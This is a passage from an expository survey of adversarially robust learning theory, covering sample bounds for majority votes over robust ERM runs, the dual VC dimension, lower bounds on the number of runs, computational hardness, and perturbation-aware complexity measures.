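Let $R^*$ be the lowest robust risk in the class. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's robust risk is at most

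$$R^*+C\left(\sqrt{\frac{R^*\,(d+\ln(1/\delta))}{n}}+\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

If $R^*=0$, only the last term of the bound remains, which is the realizable rate. If $R^*$ is large, the square root dominates and the sample complexity is of order $(d+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$. Between these cases, a smaller $R^*$ gives a tighter bound. For $d=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $n=10{,}000$, the expression in the large brackets is about 0.0024 if the best classifier has robust risk 0.01, and about 0.010 if it has robust risk 0.25.

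Montasser reaches the agnostic setting by a different route, a reduction from 2019. The learner first uses one RERM run on the full sample to find a largest part of it on which some classifier has no robust errors. It then applies boosting to that part, with the bagged vote as the classifier for each round, and returns a majority vote of majority votes. The excess robust risk is at most of order

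$$\sqrt{\frac{d\log^2 n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The additional $\log^2 n$ is about 85 at $n=10{,}000$, and the bound does not improve when $R^*$ is small.

### Who proved what, and how solid it is

| Learner | Examples needed, realizable | Examples needed, agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Montasser and colleagues, 2019 | $\frac{d\,d^*}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{d\,d^*}{\varepsilon}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\log\frac1\delta$ | $\frac{d\,d^*}{\varepsilon^2}$ times logarithms, plus $\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta$ |
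| Montasser, August 2026 | $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(d+\log\frac1\delta\right)$ | $\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(d\log^2\frac{d}{\varepsilon}+\log\frac1\delta\right)$ |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri, September 2026 | $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(d+\log\frac1\delta\right)$ | $\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(d+\log\frac1\delta\right)$ |

All entries leave out constant factors. Hanneke and Shaeiri credit Montasser with obtaining the realizable rate slightly earlier, but say they found all their own results independently, before Montasser's preprint became public. Only Hanneke and Shaeiri obtain the optimal agnostic rate, and only Montasser proves a lower bound on the number of RERM runs. Montasser's realizable bound also settles the 2022 conjecture that the VC dimension limits the complexity measure of the optimal learner.

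Both 2026 papers are preprints, and a search in early October 2026 found no published review, correction or follow-up. Montasser discloses using ChatGPT Pro and Codex in developing several ideas and proofs. Hanneke and Shaeiri write that their main technical ideas emerged from a long exchange with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5, and they take full responsibility for the content.

The realizable rate looks reliable even without a review. There are two quite different proofs of it, and the leave-one-out bound of Hanneke and Shaeiri uses only counting and the Sauer–Shelah lemma, so a reader can check every step by hand. The optimal agnostic rate has weaker support because its only proof is longer and relies on a result about choosing thresholds from another recent preprint, by Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy.

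### The numbers for VC dimension 1

Every class of VC dimension 1 is therefore robustly learnable in the realizable setting from order

$$\frac{1+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples, for any perturbation map. At $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$, the formula gives 80, the same as for ordinary learning, and again this leaves out the constant. The limit of 48 leave-one-out mistakes gives a concrete figure for the average. With 959 examples, the expected robust risk of the vote is at most $48/960$, or 5%.

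The number of examples needed also no longer depends on the size of the perturbation sets. Montasser notes that if each set has at most $k$ points, the majority vote removes the factor of $\log k$ from the number of examples that a single RERM needs.

Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to constants, in the distribution-free sense, which considers the worst case over all distributions. On a particular distribution, robust learning can still need many more examples, as it does for the mixtures of two Gaussians that Schmidt and colleagues studied.

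The 5% bound also assumes the exact vote, which would take $2^{959}$ runs of RERM. A random selection of subsets gives the same rate with far fewer runs.

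## How many robust training runs the vote needs

Sample bounds measure how many examples a learner needs, not how much computing time. For neural networks, running RERM once, even approximately, takes a complete adversarial training run, so a learner that needs few examples but a million such runs would have little practical use. The number of runs a vote needs depends on the dual VC dimension $d^*$, and a class of small VC dimension can also be hard because this number is large.

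### Points and classifiers swap roles

We can write a class as a table with one row for each classifier and one column for each point. The VC dimension is the largest number of columns on which the rows show every pattern of labels. The dual VC dimension is the largest number of rows on which the columns show every pattern. Formally, it is the largest $k$ for which some classifiers $h_1,\dots,h_k$ in the class satisfy

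$$\forall\, y_1,\dots,y_k\in\{+1,-1\}\;\; \exists\, x\in\mathcal{X}\;\; \forall i:\; h_i(x)=y_i.$$

For the cut-offs at 3 and 7, readings below 3 get the labels (−1, −1), readings between the two get (+1, −1), and readings from 7 upwards get (+1, +1). No reading gets (−1, +1), and any two cut-offs leave out at least one pattern in the same way, so $d^*=1$. Two crossing lines cut the plane into four regions, one for each pattern, but three lines make at most seven regions, too few for the eight possible patterns, so half-planes have $d^*=2$. In $q$ dimensions, half-spaces have $d^*=q$ and $d=q+1$, and if all boundaries must pass through the origin, both numbers equal $q$. Montasser notes that $d^*$ is at most a polynomial in $d$ for feed-forward networks with threshold units.

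The combined class on which every proper learner fails has $d^*=3$. Three classifiers, one from each of three groups, produce all eight possible label patterns. A signature point of one classifier gets −1 from that classifier and +1 from the other two, which gives three patterns. The centre of one of the three groups gets +1 from that group's classifier and −1 from the other two, which gives three more. The centre of a fourth group gets −1 from all three classifiers, and a point far from everything gets +1 from all three.

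No class of VC dimension 1 has a larger $d^*$, because of a general bound that Patrick Assouad proved in 1983:

$$d^*\le 2^{d+1}-1.$$

Suppose, for contradiction, that some $2^{d+1}$ classifiers show every pattern. Give each a different name, a string of $d+1$ signs. For every position $j$ in the names, there is then a point $x_j$ at which each classifier outputs the $j$-th sign of its name. Any labeling of $x_1,\dots,x_{d+1}$ is therefore produced by the classifier whose name is that string of labels. So the class shatters $d+1$ points, which contradicts its VC dimension being $d$.

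### A random selection in place of the full vote

Like an opinion poll, a random selection of classifiers estimates the share of +1 votes at a fixed point. By Hoeffding's inequality, 119 independent runs on random resamples are enough to get within 1/8 of that share with 95% probability. But the adversary chooses the point after the learner has made its selection, and it may have infinitely many points to choose from, so the estimate has to be accurate at all of them at once.

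This is uniform convergence with the roles swapped. The sampled classifiers act as the examples, and every point $x$ acts as a classifier that labels $h$ with $h(x)$. The VC dimension of this dual class is $d^*$ by definition. So a number of runs of order

$$\frac{d^*+\ln(1/\delta)}{\tau^2}$$

keeps the share of votes within $\tau$ of its true value at every point, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

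If the full vote is close, a sample of the votes can have the wrong majority. Montasser therefore proves that, on all but a small fraction of test examples, more than three quarters of the votes are right at every point of $\mathcal{U}(x)$. If the share of correct votes in the sample is always within 1/8 of the share in the full vote, at least five eighths of the sampled votes are right, so their majority is too. The accuracy $\tau$ is thus a constant, and the number of runs is of order $d^*+\ln(1/\delta)$, regardless of the number of examples. The constant factor in this bound may be large. For $d^*=3$, $\tau=1/8$ and $\delta=0.05$, the simple bound from the proof with two samples requires about 17,400 runs.

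Hanneke and Shaeiri use the same argument, but they build a separate vote for each initial stretch of the sample. Each of these roughly $3n/4$ votes needs on the order of $d^*+\ln(n/\delta)$ runs, so the total number of runs grows with $n$. Montasser avoids this by choosing the stretch at random for each run.

Both methods take far less computation than the 2019 learner, which runs RERM on every group of $k$ training examples, with $k$ of order $d$. For 1,000 examples and $k=10$, that is about $2.6\times10^{23}$ runs. Montasser gives the count as order $n^d$ and the additional computation as order $n^{dd^*}$, most of it for the enlarged list of perturbed points. The 2019 learner also uses boosting, in which each round needs the results of the previous one, whereas the runs in bagging are independent, so many machines can do them at the same time.

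### Two runs can be too few for VC dimension 1

Since $d^*$ can be exponential in $d$, one would like to replace it with something smaller. Montasser proved in August 2026 that this is impossible in general. For every $d$ and every sample size $m$, he constructs a perturbation map and a finite family of classes, each with VC dimension $d$ and dual VC dimension $2^{d+1}-1$. For every learner that makes at most $d^*-1$ runs of RERM, the family contains a class, with a robustly realizable distribution, for which

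$$\Pr\big[R_{\mathcal{U}}(A(S);\mathcal{D})>\tfrac15\big]\ge\tfrac13.$$

The learner may run RERM on any data, including invented examples, and may return any function. But its only information about which class in the family it must learn comes from the classifiers that RERM returns. This restriction is essential, because a learner that was given the class could compute RERM itself.

For $d=1$, $d^*=3$, so by the theorem two runs can be too few. The class on which proper learners fail can't be used to prove this, because all its realizable examples have label +1 and a learner can return the constant +1 without any runs. Montasser's class instead mixes the two labels evenly.

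It has $K$ classifiers $f_1,\dots,f_K$. Each point is a pair $(b,J)$, where $b$ is +1 or −1 and $J$ is either empty or contains a single index. The classifier $f_i$ gives the label $-b$ if $i$ is in $J$, and $b$ otherwise. At every point, at most one classifier therefore disagrees with all the others. A check on pairs confirms that the VC dimension is 1:

| The two points, with $i\ne j$ | Missing pattern | Reason |
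|---|---|---|
| one has empty $J$ | two patterns | all classifiers give that point the same label |
| $(+1,\{i\})$ and $(+1,\{j\})$ | (−1, −1) | only $f_i$ gives −1 at the first, only $f_j$ at the second |
| $(-1,\{i\})$ and $(-1,\{j\})$ | (+1, +1) | only $f_i$ gives +1 at the first, only $f_j$ at the second |
| $(+1,\{i\})$ and $(-1,\{i\})$ | (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) | every classifier gives them opposite labels |
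| $(+1,\{i\})$ and $(-1,\{j\})$ | (−1, +1) | the first label needs $f_i$, the second $f_j$ |

On three classifiers, the points produce all eight patterns:

| Point | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $f_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(+1,\varnothing)$ | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| $(+1,\{1\})$ | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| $(+1,\{2\})$ | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| $(+1,\{3\})$ | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| $(-1,\varnothing)$ | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| $(-1,\{1\})$ | +1 | −1 | −1 |
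| $(-1,\{2\})$ | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| $(-1,\{3\})$ | −1 | −1 | +1 |

On four classifiers, no point splits the votes two against two, so $d^*=3$.

The distribution depends on a target classifier $f_t$ that the learner doesn't know. Each example has a label $Y$, chosen by a fair coin toss, and a random set $A$ of indices. The set never contains $t$ and contains each other index with probability 2999/3000. The adversary may use the points $(Y,\varnothing)$ and $(Y,\{i\})$ for all $i$ in $A$. The classifier $f_i$ makes a robust error on the example exactly when $i$ is in $A$. The target therefore has zero robust risk, and every other classifier has a robust risk of 2999/3000.

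Montasser chooses $K$ after $m$, so $K$ can be large enough to offset the extra classifiers that more examples rule out. With $K=3000^{m+1}$, about 3,000 wrong classifiers still have no robust errors on the whole sample, and nothing in the sample distinguishes the target from them. The probability that either of two runs returns the target is therefore at most 2/3000.

Suppose the two runs return $f_1$ and $f_2$. The correct label at $(b,J)$ is always $b$, because an example with label $Y$ comes only with points whose first entry is $Y$. Where $f_1$ and $f_2$ agree, they are right. They disagree at four points:

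| Point | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | Every other classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(+1,\{1\})$ | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| $(-1,\{2\})$ | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| $(+1,\{2\})$ | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| $(-1,\{1\})$ | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Neither $f_1$ nor $f_2$ distinguishes between the first two points or between the last two, but in each pair, one point should get +1 and the other −1.

A learner that could read the entry $b$ would return it, so the construction has to disguise the points. It makes many copies of the whole set of points, called blocks, and renames the points in each block in an independent random order. Each example comes from a random block. A training example reveals part of the naming in its own block, but the test example almost certainly comes from a block the learner has not seen. There, the learner finds two names, $u$ and $v$, at which $f_1$ outputs −1 and $f_2$ outputs +1. One is $(+1,\{1\})$ and the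 other is $(-1,\{2\})$, and swapping them would change nothing the learner can observe.

Whatever labels the learner has chosen for $u$ and $v$, there are four equally likely cases:

| Which name is $(+1,\{1\})$ | Test label $Y=+1$ | Test label $Y=-1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $u$ | the adversary plays $u$, correct label +1 | the adversary plays $v$, correct label −1 |
| $v$ | the adversary plays $v$, correct label +1 | the adversary plays $u$, correct label −1 |

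The name $u$ appears once with each correct label, and so does $v$. Any choice of labels is therefore wrong in exactly two of the four cases, so the robust risk is about 1/2.

RERM often has many equally good classifiers to choose from, and if its rule for breaking ties depends on the hidden names, its choice could reveal which point is which. But two choices among $K$ classifiers carry little information, at most about 254 bits for $m=10$, and each block has its own random order. Montasser uses enough blocks, about 88 million in this case, that the choices reveal almost nothing about a typical one. After all these small losses, the expected robust risk is still above 0.49. If the risk exceeded 1/5 with probability less than 1/3, its average would be below 0.47, so it must exceed 1/5 with probability at least 1/3.

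If three runs return three different classifiers, their majority vote has no robust errors, since at most one voter is wrong at any point. For larger $d$, Montasser lets $J$ contain up to $2^d-1$ indices, so that many voters can be wrong at the same point. A majority that survives this needs

$$2\,(2^d-1)+1=2^{d+1}-1$$

different voters, which is exactly $d^*$. This is already 2,047 for $d=10$.

Classes of VC dimension 1 are therefore only mildly hard in this second sense. Some need at least three runs, but because their $d^*$ is at most 3, a number of runs that depends only on $\delta$ is always enough. The exponential lower bound also does not apply to half-spaces and threshold networks, whose $d^*$ is moderate.

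### Without an adversary, three runs are always enough

Ordinary learning has no such dependence on $d^*$. Split the sample into three equal parts, run ERM on each, and take a majority vote. Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Majority-of-Three*, showed that this vote has the optimal expected risk, which a single ERM cannot guarantee, and conjectured that it is also optimal with high probability. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved the conjecture. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the risk of the vote is at most

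$$10^7\cdot\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

for every class of VC dimension $d\ge1$ and every way of breaking ties. Only the rate is optimal. For $d=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound says nothing until $n$ reaches about 40 million.

Three runs are enough because their majority vote is wrong at $x$ only if at least two of them are. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a single run errs at $x$. The runs use separate data, so any two of them both err at $x$ with probability $p(x)^2$. There are three pairs of runs, so the expected risk of the vote is at most three times the average of $p(x)^2$. Squaring $p(x)$ removes the logarithm that appears in the bound for a single ERM.

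This calculation fixes $x$ before the runs, but the adversary sees all three classifiers and then searches $\mathcal{U}(x)$ for a point where two of them fail. In Montasser's class for $d=2$, the set $J$ can hold three indices, so for any three wrong classifiers that RERM returns, there is a point that all three mislabel. The adversary can nearly always reach that point.

### When a single run is hard

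So far we have counted each run as one step, however long it takes. If RERM can be done efficiently and $d^*$ is moderate, bagging gives an efficient robust learner in the realizable setting. Whether RERM is efficient depends on the class and the perturbation sets.

Half-spaces are the best-understood favourable case. A half-space whose boundary passes through the origin labels $x$ by the sign of $w\cdot x$, and the worst perturbation is easy to find. As in the example with two Gaussians, an adversary that may change each coordinate by at most $\gamma$ can lower the score $y\,(w\cdot x)$ by up to $\gamma\sum_j|w_j|$. For $w=(2,-1)$, $x=(3,1)$, $y=+1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the score falls from 5 to 3.5, which is still positive, so the half-space is robustly correct at $x$.

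Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020) showed in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* how to turn such a test into an efficient RERM when some half-space has no robust errors on the sample. The vectors $w$ with no robust errors on the sample form a convex set, and the ellipsoid method finds a point in it.

1. Start with an ellipsoid that is large enough to contain solutions, and test its centre $w$ on every example.
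2. If $w$ fails, take an example with label $y$ and a perturbation $z$ at which $w$ is wrong. Every solution $w'$ must satisfy $y\,(w'\cdot z)>0$, and $w$ does not, so this condition rules out at least half of the ellipsoid.
3. Enclose the rest in a smaller ellipsoid and repeat.

The number of repetitions grows like $q^2$ times the number of bits needed to write down the data and a solution. The method also works for more complicated perturbation sets if they have an efficient separation procedure, which takes a point $z$ and either confirms that $z$ is in $\mathcal{U}(x)$ or returns a hyperplane separating $z$ from $\mathcal{U}(x)$. The sets need not be convex, because a half-space that is right on all of $\mathcal{U}(x)$ is also right on its convex hull, so a separation procedure for the hull is enough. At least an approximate separation procedure is also necessary, because without one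 nobody can efficiently compute the robust loss of a given half-space.

The same paper gives an efficient learner for balls in any of the usual $\ell_p$ norms when each label flips at random with a fixed probability below 1/2. In the fully agnostic setting, learning half-spaces is computationally intractable under standard assumptions, even without an adversary.

Replacing the linear score with a quadratic one can make robust learning intractable in the realizable setting too. The classifier then outputs +1 where a quadratic expression in the $q$ coordinates is positive. The class has VC dimension $(q+1)(q+2)/2$, or 5,151 for $q=100$, so a modest number of examples is enough for a robust learner. Ordinary learning is also fast, because the classifier is a half-space in the coordinates and their products. But Montasser, Goel and colleagues cite a 2019 proof that no efficient algorithm can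 learn this class robustly when every coordinate may change by up to $\gamma$, even to an accuracy slightly better than guessing. Part of the difficulty is finding the worst perturbation, because minimizing a quadratic expression over a box is NP-hard in general.

An easy learning task can become intractable when the adversary may change a single bit. Cryptographic assumptions imply that some classes have small VC dimension but no efficient learner. If we attach to every input of such a class an extra bit that gives the correct label, an ordinary learner only has to read that bit. If the adversary may flip the bit, a robust classifier has to predict the label without relying on it, so an efficient robust learner would also learn the original class efficiently. Bagging still needs few examples here, but each run of RERM is intractable.

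Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, also prove computational hardness, assuming only that a hard PAC learning problem exists. They show that no non-trivial class can be learned robustly for all distributions if an adversary can change one input bit. This does not contradict the positive results on voting, because the paper defines the correct label of a perturbed point as the label the target classifier gives to that point, not the label of the original example.

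Earlier, *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) listed three possible reasons why learned classifiers are not robust: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, or finding one takes too much computation. It proves that the third can occur on its own, using tasks that require little data but are intractable for statistical query algorithms, which can use only approximate averages over the distribution, not individual examples.

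## Measures of complexity that take the perturbations into account

The optimal bound of order $(d+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ holds for every perturbation map. For one particular map, a learner may need far fewer examples, and it may succeed even when $d$ is infinite. Montasser and colleagues gave an extreme example in 2019. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be infinite, let $\mathcal{H}$ contain all classifiers on it, and let $\mathcal{U}(x)=\mathcal{X}$ for every $x$. The class shatters every finite set, so its VC dimension is infinite. But a classifier that uses both labels has robust loss 1 on every example, because the adversary can move any point anywhere. The learner therefore only needs to consider "always +1" and "always −1", and in the realizable setting it can tell from a single example which one is right.

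Montasser and colleagues gave a less artificial example in 2022, using half-spaces through the origin. The points have infinitely many coordinates, and the adversary may change all but the first $r$ of them by any amount. If a half-space has nonzero weight on a changeable coordinate, the adversary can always flip the predicted label. The learner can therefore delete those coordinates and learn a half-space in $r$ dimensions, although the VC dimension of the original class is infinite.

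So a finite VC dimension is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary. A number that is finite exactly when robust learning is possible must depend on both $\mathcal{H}$ and $\mathcal{U}$.

### Shattering whole perturbation sets

The most direct idea is to demand that the classifiers produce every pattern of labels on entire perturbation sets instead of single points. A class shatters the perturbation sets of $x_1,\dots,x_k$ if

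$$\forall\, y_1,\dots,y_k\in\{+1,-1\}\;\; \exists\, h\in\mathcal{H}\;\; \forall i\;\; \forall z\in\mathcal{U}(x_i):\; h(z)=y_i.$$

We write $\mathrm{vc}_{\mathcal{U}}(\mathcal{H})$ for the largest such $k$. It is 1 for the cut-offs with radius 0.5. The cut-off at 4 gives +1 on the whole interval from 4.5 to 5.5 around the reading 5, and the cut-off at 6 gives −1 on all of it. Two intervals are too many, as two points were, because no cut-off gives +1 on the lower one and −1 on the higher one.

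For half-spaces and Euclidean balls of radius $\gamma$, this number agrees with the fat-shattering dimension at scale $\gamma$, an older measure that counts a pattern only if every point lies at least $\gamma$ from the boundary. It can be much smaller than the VC dimension. Suppose all points lie within distance 1 of the origin and the boundaries pass through the origin. If a half-space with unit vector $w$ produces the pattern $y_1,\dots,y_k$ on whole balls, then $y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\ge\gamma$ for every $i$, and adding these up gives

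$$k\gamma\;\le\; w\cdot\sum_i y_ix_i\;\le\;\Big\|\sum_i y_ix_i\Big\|.$$

For random signs $y_i$, the squared length on the right averages $\sum_i\|x_i\|^2\le k$, so at least one choice of signs gives a length of at most $\sqrt{k}$. Hence $k\le 1/\gamma^2$. With $\gamma=0.1$, the class shatters at most 100 balls, however many coordinates the points have.

Robust learning requires a finite $\mathrm{vc}_{\mathcal{U}}$. If the class shatters $2m$ perturbation sets, an opponent can label them by tossing coins, and a learner with $m$ examples has to guess at least half of the labels, as in the proof for infinite VC dimension.

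It is not sufficient. The 2019 paper proves this with pairs of intervals that touch at one point. On an unbounded number line with radius 0.5, take the readings $3i$ and $3i+1$ for $i=1,2,3,\dots$ The first pair is 3 and 4, with intervals from 2.5 to 3.5 and from 3.5 to 4.5, which share only the point 3.5. The second pair is 6 and 7, which share 6.5, and so on. Every classifier in the class gives +1 on the left interval of each pair and −1 on the right interval, except that the shared point may get either label. The class contains a classifier for every way of labelling the shared points, and all of them give +1 on the rest of the line. (The printed definition has the signs reversed in one of its two cases, but the lines that follow it require this version.)

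No interval can be entirely +1 under one classifier and entirely −1 under another, so $\mathrm{vc}_{\mathcal{U}}=0$. In each pair, the left interval, such as the one around 3, can be entirely +1 but never entirely −1, while the right interval, such as the one around 4, can be entirely −1 but never entirely +1. Any other interval of length 1 contains points that every classifier labels +1, so it can't be entirely −1.

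To see that robust learning is impossible, suppose an opponent tosses a fair coin for each of $2m$ pairs. If the coin lands heads, the left reading of the pair occurs, with label +1. If it lands tails, the right reading occurs, with label −1. All $2m$ chosen readings are equally likely. Some member of the class has zero robust risk, because it can give each shared point the label of the reading that occurs. After $m$ examples, the learner knows nothing about the coin for at least half of the pairs. Its label for the shared point of such a pair is wrong with probability 1/2, and the adversary can move the reading there. The expected robust risk is therefore at least 1/4 for every learner, including those that vote. Without an adversary there would be nothing to learn, since all members of the class give the same label to every reading that occurs.

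### Letting the original point depend on the label

In the counterexample, the learner is uncertain about the shared points, and each of them can come from two different readings with opposite labels. Montasser and colleagues turned this into a second definition. A class robustly shatters the points $z_1,\dots,z_k$ if there are points $x_1^+,x_1^-,\dots,x_k^+,x_k^-$ such that $z_i$ lies in both $\mathcal{U}(x_i^+)$ and $\mathcal{U}(x_i^-)$, and

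$$\forall\, y_1,\dots,y_k\in\{+1,-1\}\;\; \exists\, h\in\mathcal{H}\;\; \forall i\;\; \forall z\in\mathcal{U}(x_i^{y_i}):\; h(z)=y_i.$$

The robust shattering dimension, $\mathrm{rs}_{\mathcal{U}}(\mathcal{H})$, is the largest $k$ for which this is possible. With the touching intervals, we can take $z_1=3.5$, $x_1^+=3$ and $x_1^-=4$, and choose points for every other pair in the same way, so the dimension is infinite.

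The new measure lies between the two earlier ones,

$$\mathrm{vc}_{\mathcal{U}}(\mathcal{H})\le\mathrm{rs}_{\mathcal{U}}(\mathcal{H})\le\mathrm{vc}(\mathcal{H}).$$

The first inequality comes from choosing $x_i^+=x_i^-$. The second holds because a class that robustly shatters $z_1,\dots,z_k$ also shatters them in the ordinary sense. Both gaps can be infinite. The touching intervals are an example for the first. An example for the second is the class of all classifiers that give −1 at finitely many points of the line and +1 elsewhere. This class shatters every finite set, but none of its classifiers gives −1 on a whole interval, so its robust shattering dimension is 0.

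The coin-tossing argument works whenever the class robustly shatters many points, since the learner must commit to one label at $z_i$ without knowing whether $x_i^+$ or $x_i^-$ occurs. It leads to the lower bounds

$$\Omega\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{rs}_{\mathcal{U}}(\mathcal{H})+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad \Omega\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{rs}_{\mathcal{U}}(\mathcal{H})+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

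in the realizable and the agnostic setting, where $\Omega$ means "at least of this order". The first bound uses a distribution with one common and many rare examples. For the second, $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ both occur for every $i$, one slightly more often than the other, and the learner has to find out which. Montasser and colleagues did not know in 2019 whether a finite robust shattering dimension is also sufficient. Three years later they found a measure that does decide robust learnability, by a different route.

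### A graph whose vertices are data sets

Their construction extends the one-inclusion graph, which Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth introduced for ordinary learning in 1994. In the original graph, the vertices are the label patterns that a class produces on $n$ fixed points, and an edge joins two patterns that differ at one point. For cut-offs on the readings 2, 5 and 8 the graph is a path:

$$(-,-,-)\;\to\;(-,-,+)\;\to\;(-,+,+)\;\to\;(+,+,+).$$

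A choice of arrows is called an orientation, and each orientation gives a learner. Suppose the learner knows that 2 has label −1 and 8 has label +1, and has to label 5. Both middle patterns fit these labels. The arrow between them points to $(-,+,+)$, so the learner answers +1. If the true pattern is $(-,-,+)$, this answer is a mistake, and it corresponds to the arrow leaving that vertex for $(-,+,+)$. The number of leave-one-out mistakes on a pattern therefore equals its number of outgoing arrows. A class of VC dimension $d$ has an orientation with at most $d$ outgoing arrows per vertex, so the expected risk after $n-1$ examples is at most $d/n$.

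This fails when an adversary picks the test point. The learner then receives some $z$ in $\mathcal{U}(x)$ instead of a fresh example $x$, and $z$ does not come from the same distribution as the training points. Different choices of $z$ also lead to different graphs, whose arrows may give contradictory labels within a single perturbation set.

Montasser and colleagues therefore use one graph for all possible training sets and test points, the global one-inclusion graph.

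- **Vertices.** Each vertex is a set of $n$ labeled examples on which some member of $\mathcal{H}$ has no robust errors. All such data sets are in the graph, and an example may occur in one more than once.
- **Edges.** Two data sets are neighbours if they share $n-1$ examples, their remaining examples $(x,y)$ and $(\tilde{x},\tilde{y})$ have opposite labels, and $\mathcal{U}(x)$ and $\mathcal{U}(\tilde{x})$ have a point $z$ in common. There is one edge for each such $z$.
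- **Adversarial out-degree.** For a given orientation, this is the number of examples in a data set that have at least one outgoing edge. Several outgoing edges for the same example count once, because the robust loss on an example is never more than 1.

To predict the label of a point $z$ from $n-1$ training examples, the learner lists every original example that could have led to $z$. These are the pairs $(x,y)$ with $z\in\mathcal{U}(x)$ for which some member of $\mathcal{H}$ is robustly right on the training examples and on $(x,y)$. If all candidates have the same label, the learner returns it. Otherwise, the learner adds each candidate to the training examples to form a data set, and a directed edge joins every two data sets whose candidates have opposite labels. The learner looks for a data set for which all its edges for this $z$ point towards it, and returns the label of its candidate.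 Two data sets whose candidates have opposite labels can't both meet this condition, since the edge between them points towards only one. If no data set meets it, the learner returns +1.

If the learner trains on all but one example of a data set, and the left-out example has no outgoing edge, the learner predicts the correct label at every $z$ in that example's perturbation set and makes no robust error. So if every adversarial out-degree is at most $k$, the expected robust risk after $n-1$ examples is at most $k/n$.

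The two extreme examples above give very different graphs. When the adversary can move any point anywhere, all labels in a robustly realizable data set are equal. For $n\ge2$, two neighbours would share at least one example and so agree on all labels, so the graph has no edges. The learner therefore makes no errors once it has one example. With $n$ pairs of touching intervals, choosing one reading from each pair gives $2^n$ data sets that form an $n$-dimensional cube. Each data set has $n$ neighbours, one per example, so there are $n2^{n-1}$ edges. Under any orientation, each edge adds one to the out-degree of one data set, so the average out-degree is $n/2$ and at least one data set has out-degree $n/2$ or more.

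The measure from 2022 is based on this contrast. Let $\mathfrak{D}_{\mathcal{U}}(\mathcal{H})$ be the largest $n$ for which the graph of data sets of size $n$ has a finite part where every orientation leaves some vertex with an adversarial out-degree of at least $n/3$. A class is robustly learnable if and only if this number is finite. In the realizable setting, the number of examples needed is at least of order $\mathfrak{D}_{\mathcal{U}}/\varepsilon$ and at most of order

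$$\frac{\mathfrak{D}_{\mathcal{U}}}{\varepsilon}\log^2\frac{\mathfrak{D}_{\mathcal{U}}}{\varepsilon}+\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

In the agnostic setting, the same upper bound holds with $\varepsilon^2$ in place of the $\varepsilon$ outside the logarithm.

| Class and perturbation map | $\mathrm{vc}_{\mathcal{U}}$ | $\mathrm{rs}_{\mathcal{U}}$ | $\mathfrak{D}_{\mathcal{U}}$ | VC dimension | Robustly learnable |
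|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs, radius 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | yes |
| All classifiers, $\mathcal{U}(x)=\mathcal{X}$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | infinite | yes |
| Half-spaces, adversary controls all but $r$ coordinates | $r$ | $r$ | from $r$ to $3r$ | infinite | yes |
| −1 at finitely many points of the line, radius 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | infinite | yes |
| Touching intervals | 0 | infinite | infinite | infinite | no |

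The 3 for the cut-offs comes from the threshold $n/3$, because a single outgoing edge is already enough when $n=3$. Like the sample bounds, the measure is meaningful only up to constant factors.

The learner with the best orientation is also close to optimal for every pair of class and perturbation map. With $2n-1$ examples, its worst expected robust risk is at most four times that of any other learner with $n$ examples. The proof turns a competing learner $A$ into an orientation. For each data set of $2n$ examples, $A$ is trained on $n$ random draws from the set and tested on an example that the draws missed. If $A$ makes a robust error on that example with probability below 1/2, all edges of the example point towards the data set. An edge cannot point towards both of its data sets, because $A$ gives their common point $z$ only one label. If $A$ has worst expected robust risk $E$, at most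 $8nE$ examples per data set can have outgoing edges. The best orientation has no larger a maximum, and dividing by $2n$ gives $4E$. The graph is usually infinite, so this result is statistical and does not give a practical algorithm.

### Knowing the perturbations of unseen points

The graph-based learner takes into account which unseen examples could have been perturbed into the test point, so it uses $\mathcal{U}$ on the whole domain. Adversarial training and the 2019 learner use $\mathcal{U}$ only on the training points. Montasser and colleagues call such learners local and prove that they can be far from optimal.

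The example has columns of three points. Every classifier in the class labels the top point of each column +1 and the bottom point −1, and the middle points can have any pattern of labels. In each column, a coin toss decides whether the adversary can reach the middle point only from the top or only from the bottom. The data distribution is uniform over the top and bottom points of $3m$ columns.

A learner that knows $\mathcal{U}$ needs no examples. It looks up where each middle point can come from and labels it accordingly. A local learner with $m$ examples has seen at most $m$ columns and must guess the label of the middle point in the other $2m$. Each wrong guess causes a robust error on one of $6m$ equally likely points, so the expected robust risk is at least

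$$2m\cdot\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{6m}=\frac16.$$

The published class has infinitely many columns, and local learners fail on it at every sample size. A version with only $3m$ columns has VC dimension $3m$, and a local learner still needs more than $m$ examples, even though the problem requires none.

This is compatible with the optimal bounds from 2026. Bagging is also local, since it uses the perturbation map only when it runs RERM on training examples. It achieves the best rate that holds for all maps when only $d$ is known, but on a favourable map it may use many more examples than necessary. The paper mentions randomized smoothing as a non-local method for neural networks. It classifies an input by a vote over many noisy copies, so it takes possible perturbations into account at prediction time.

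### What became of the conjectures

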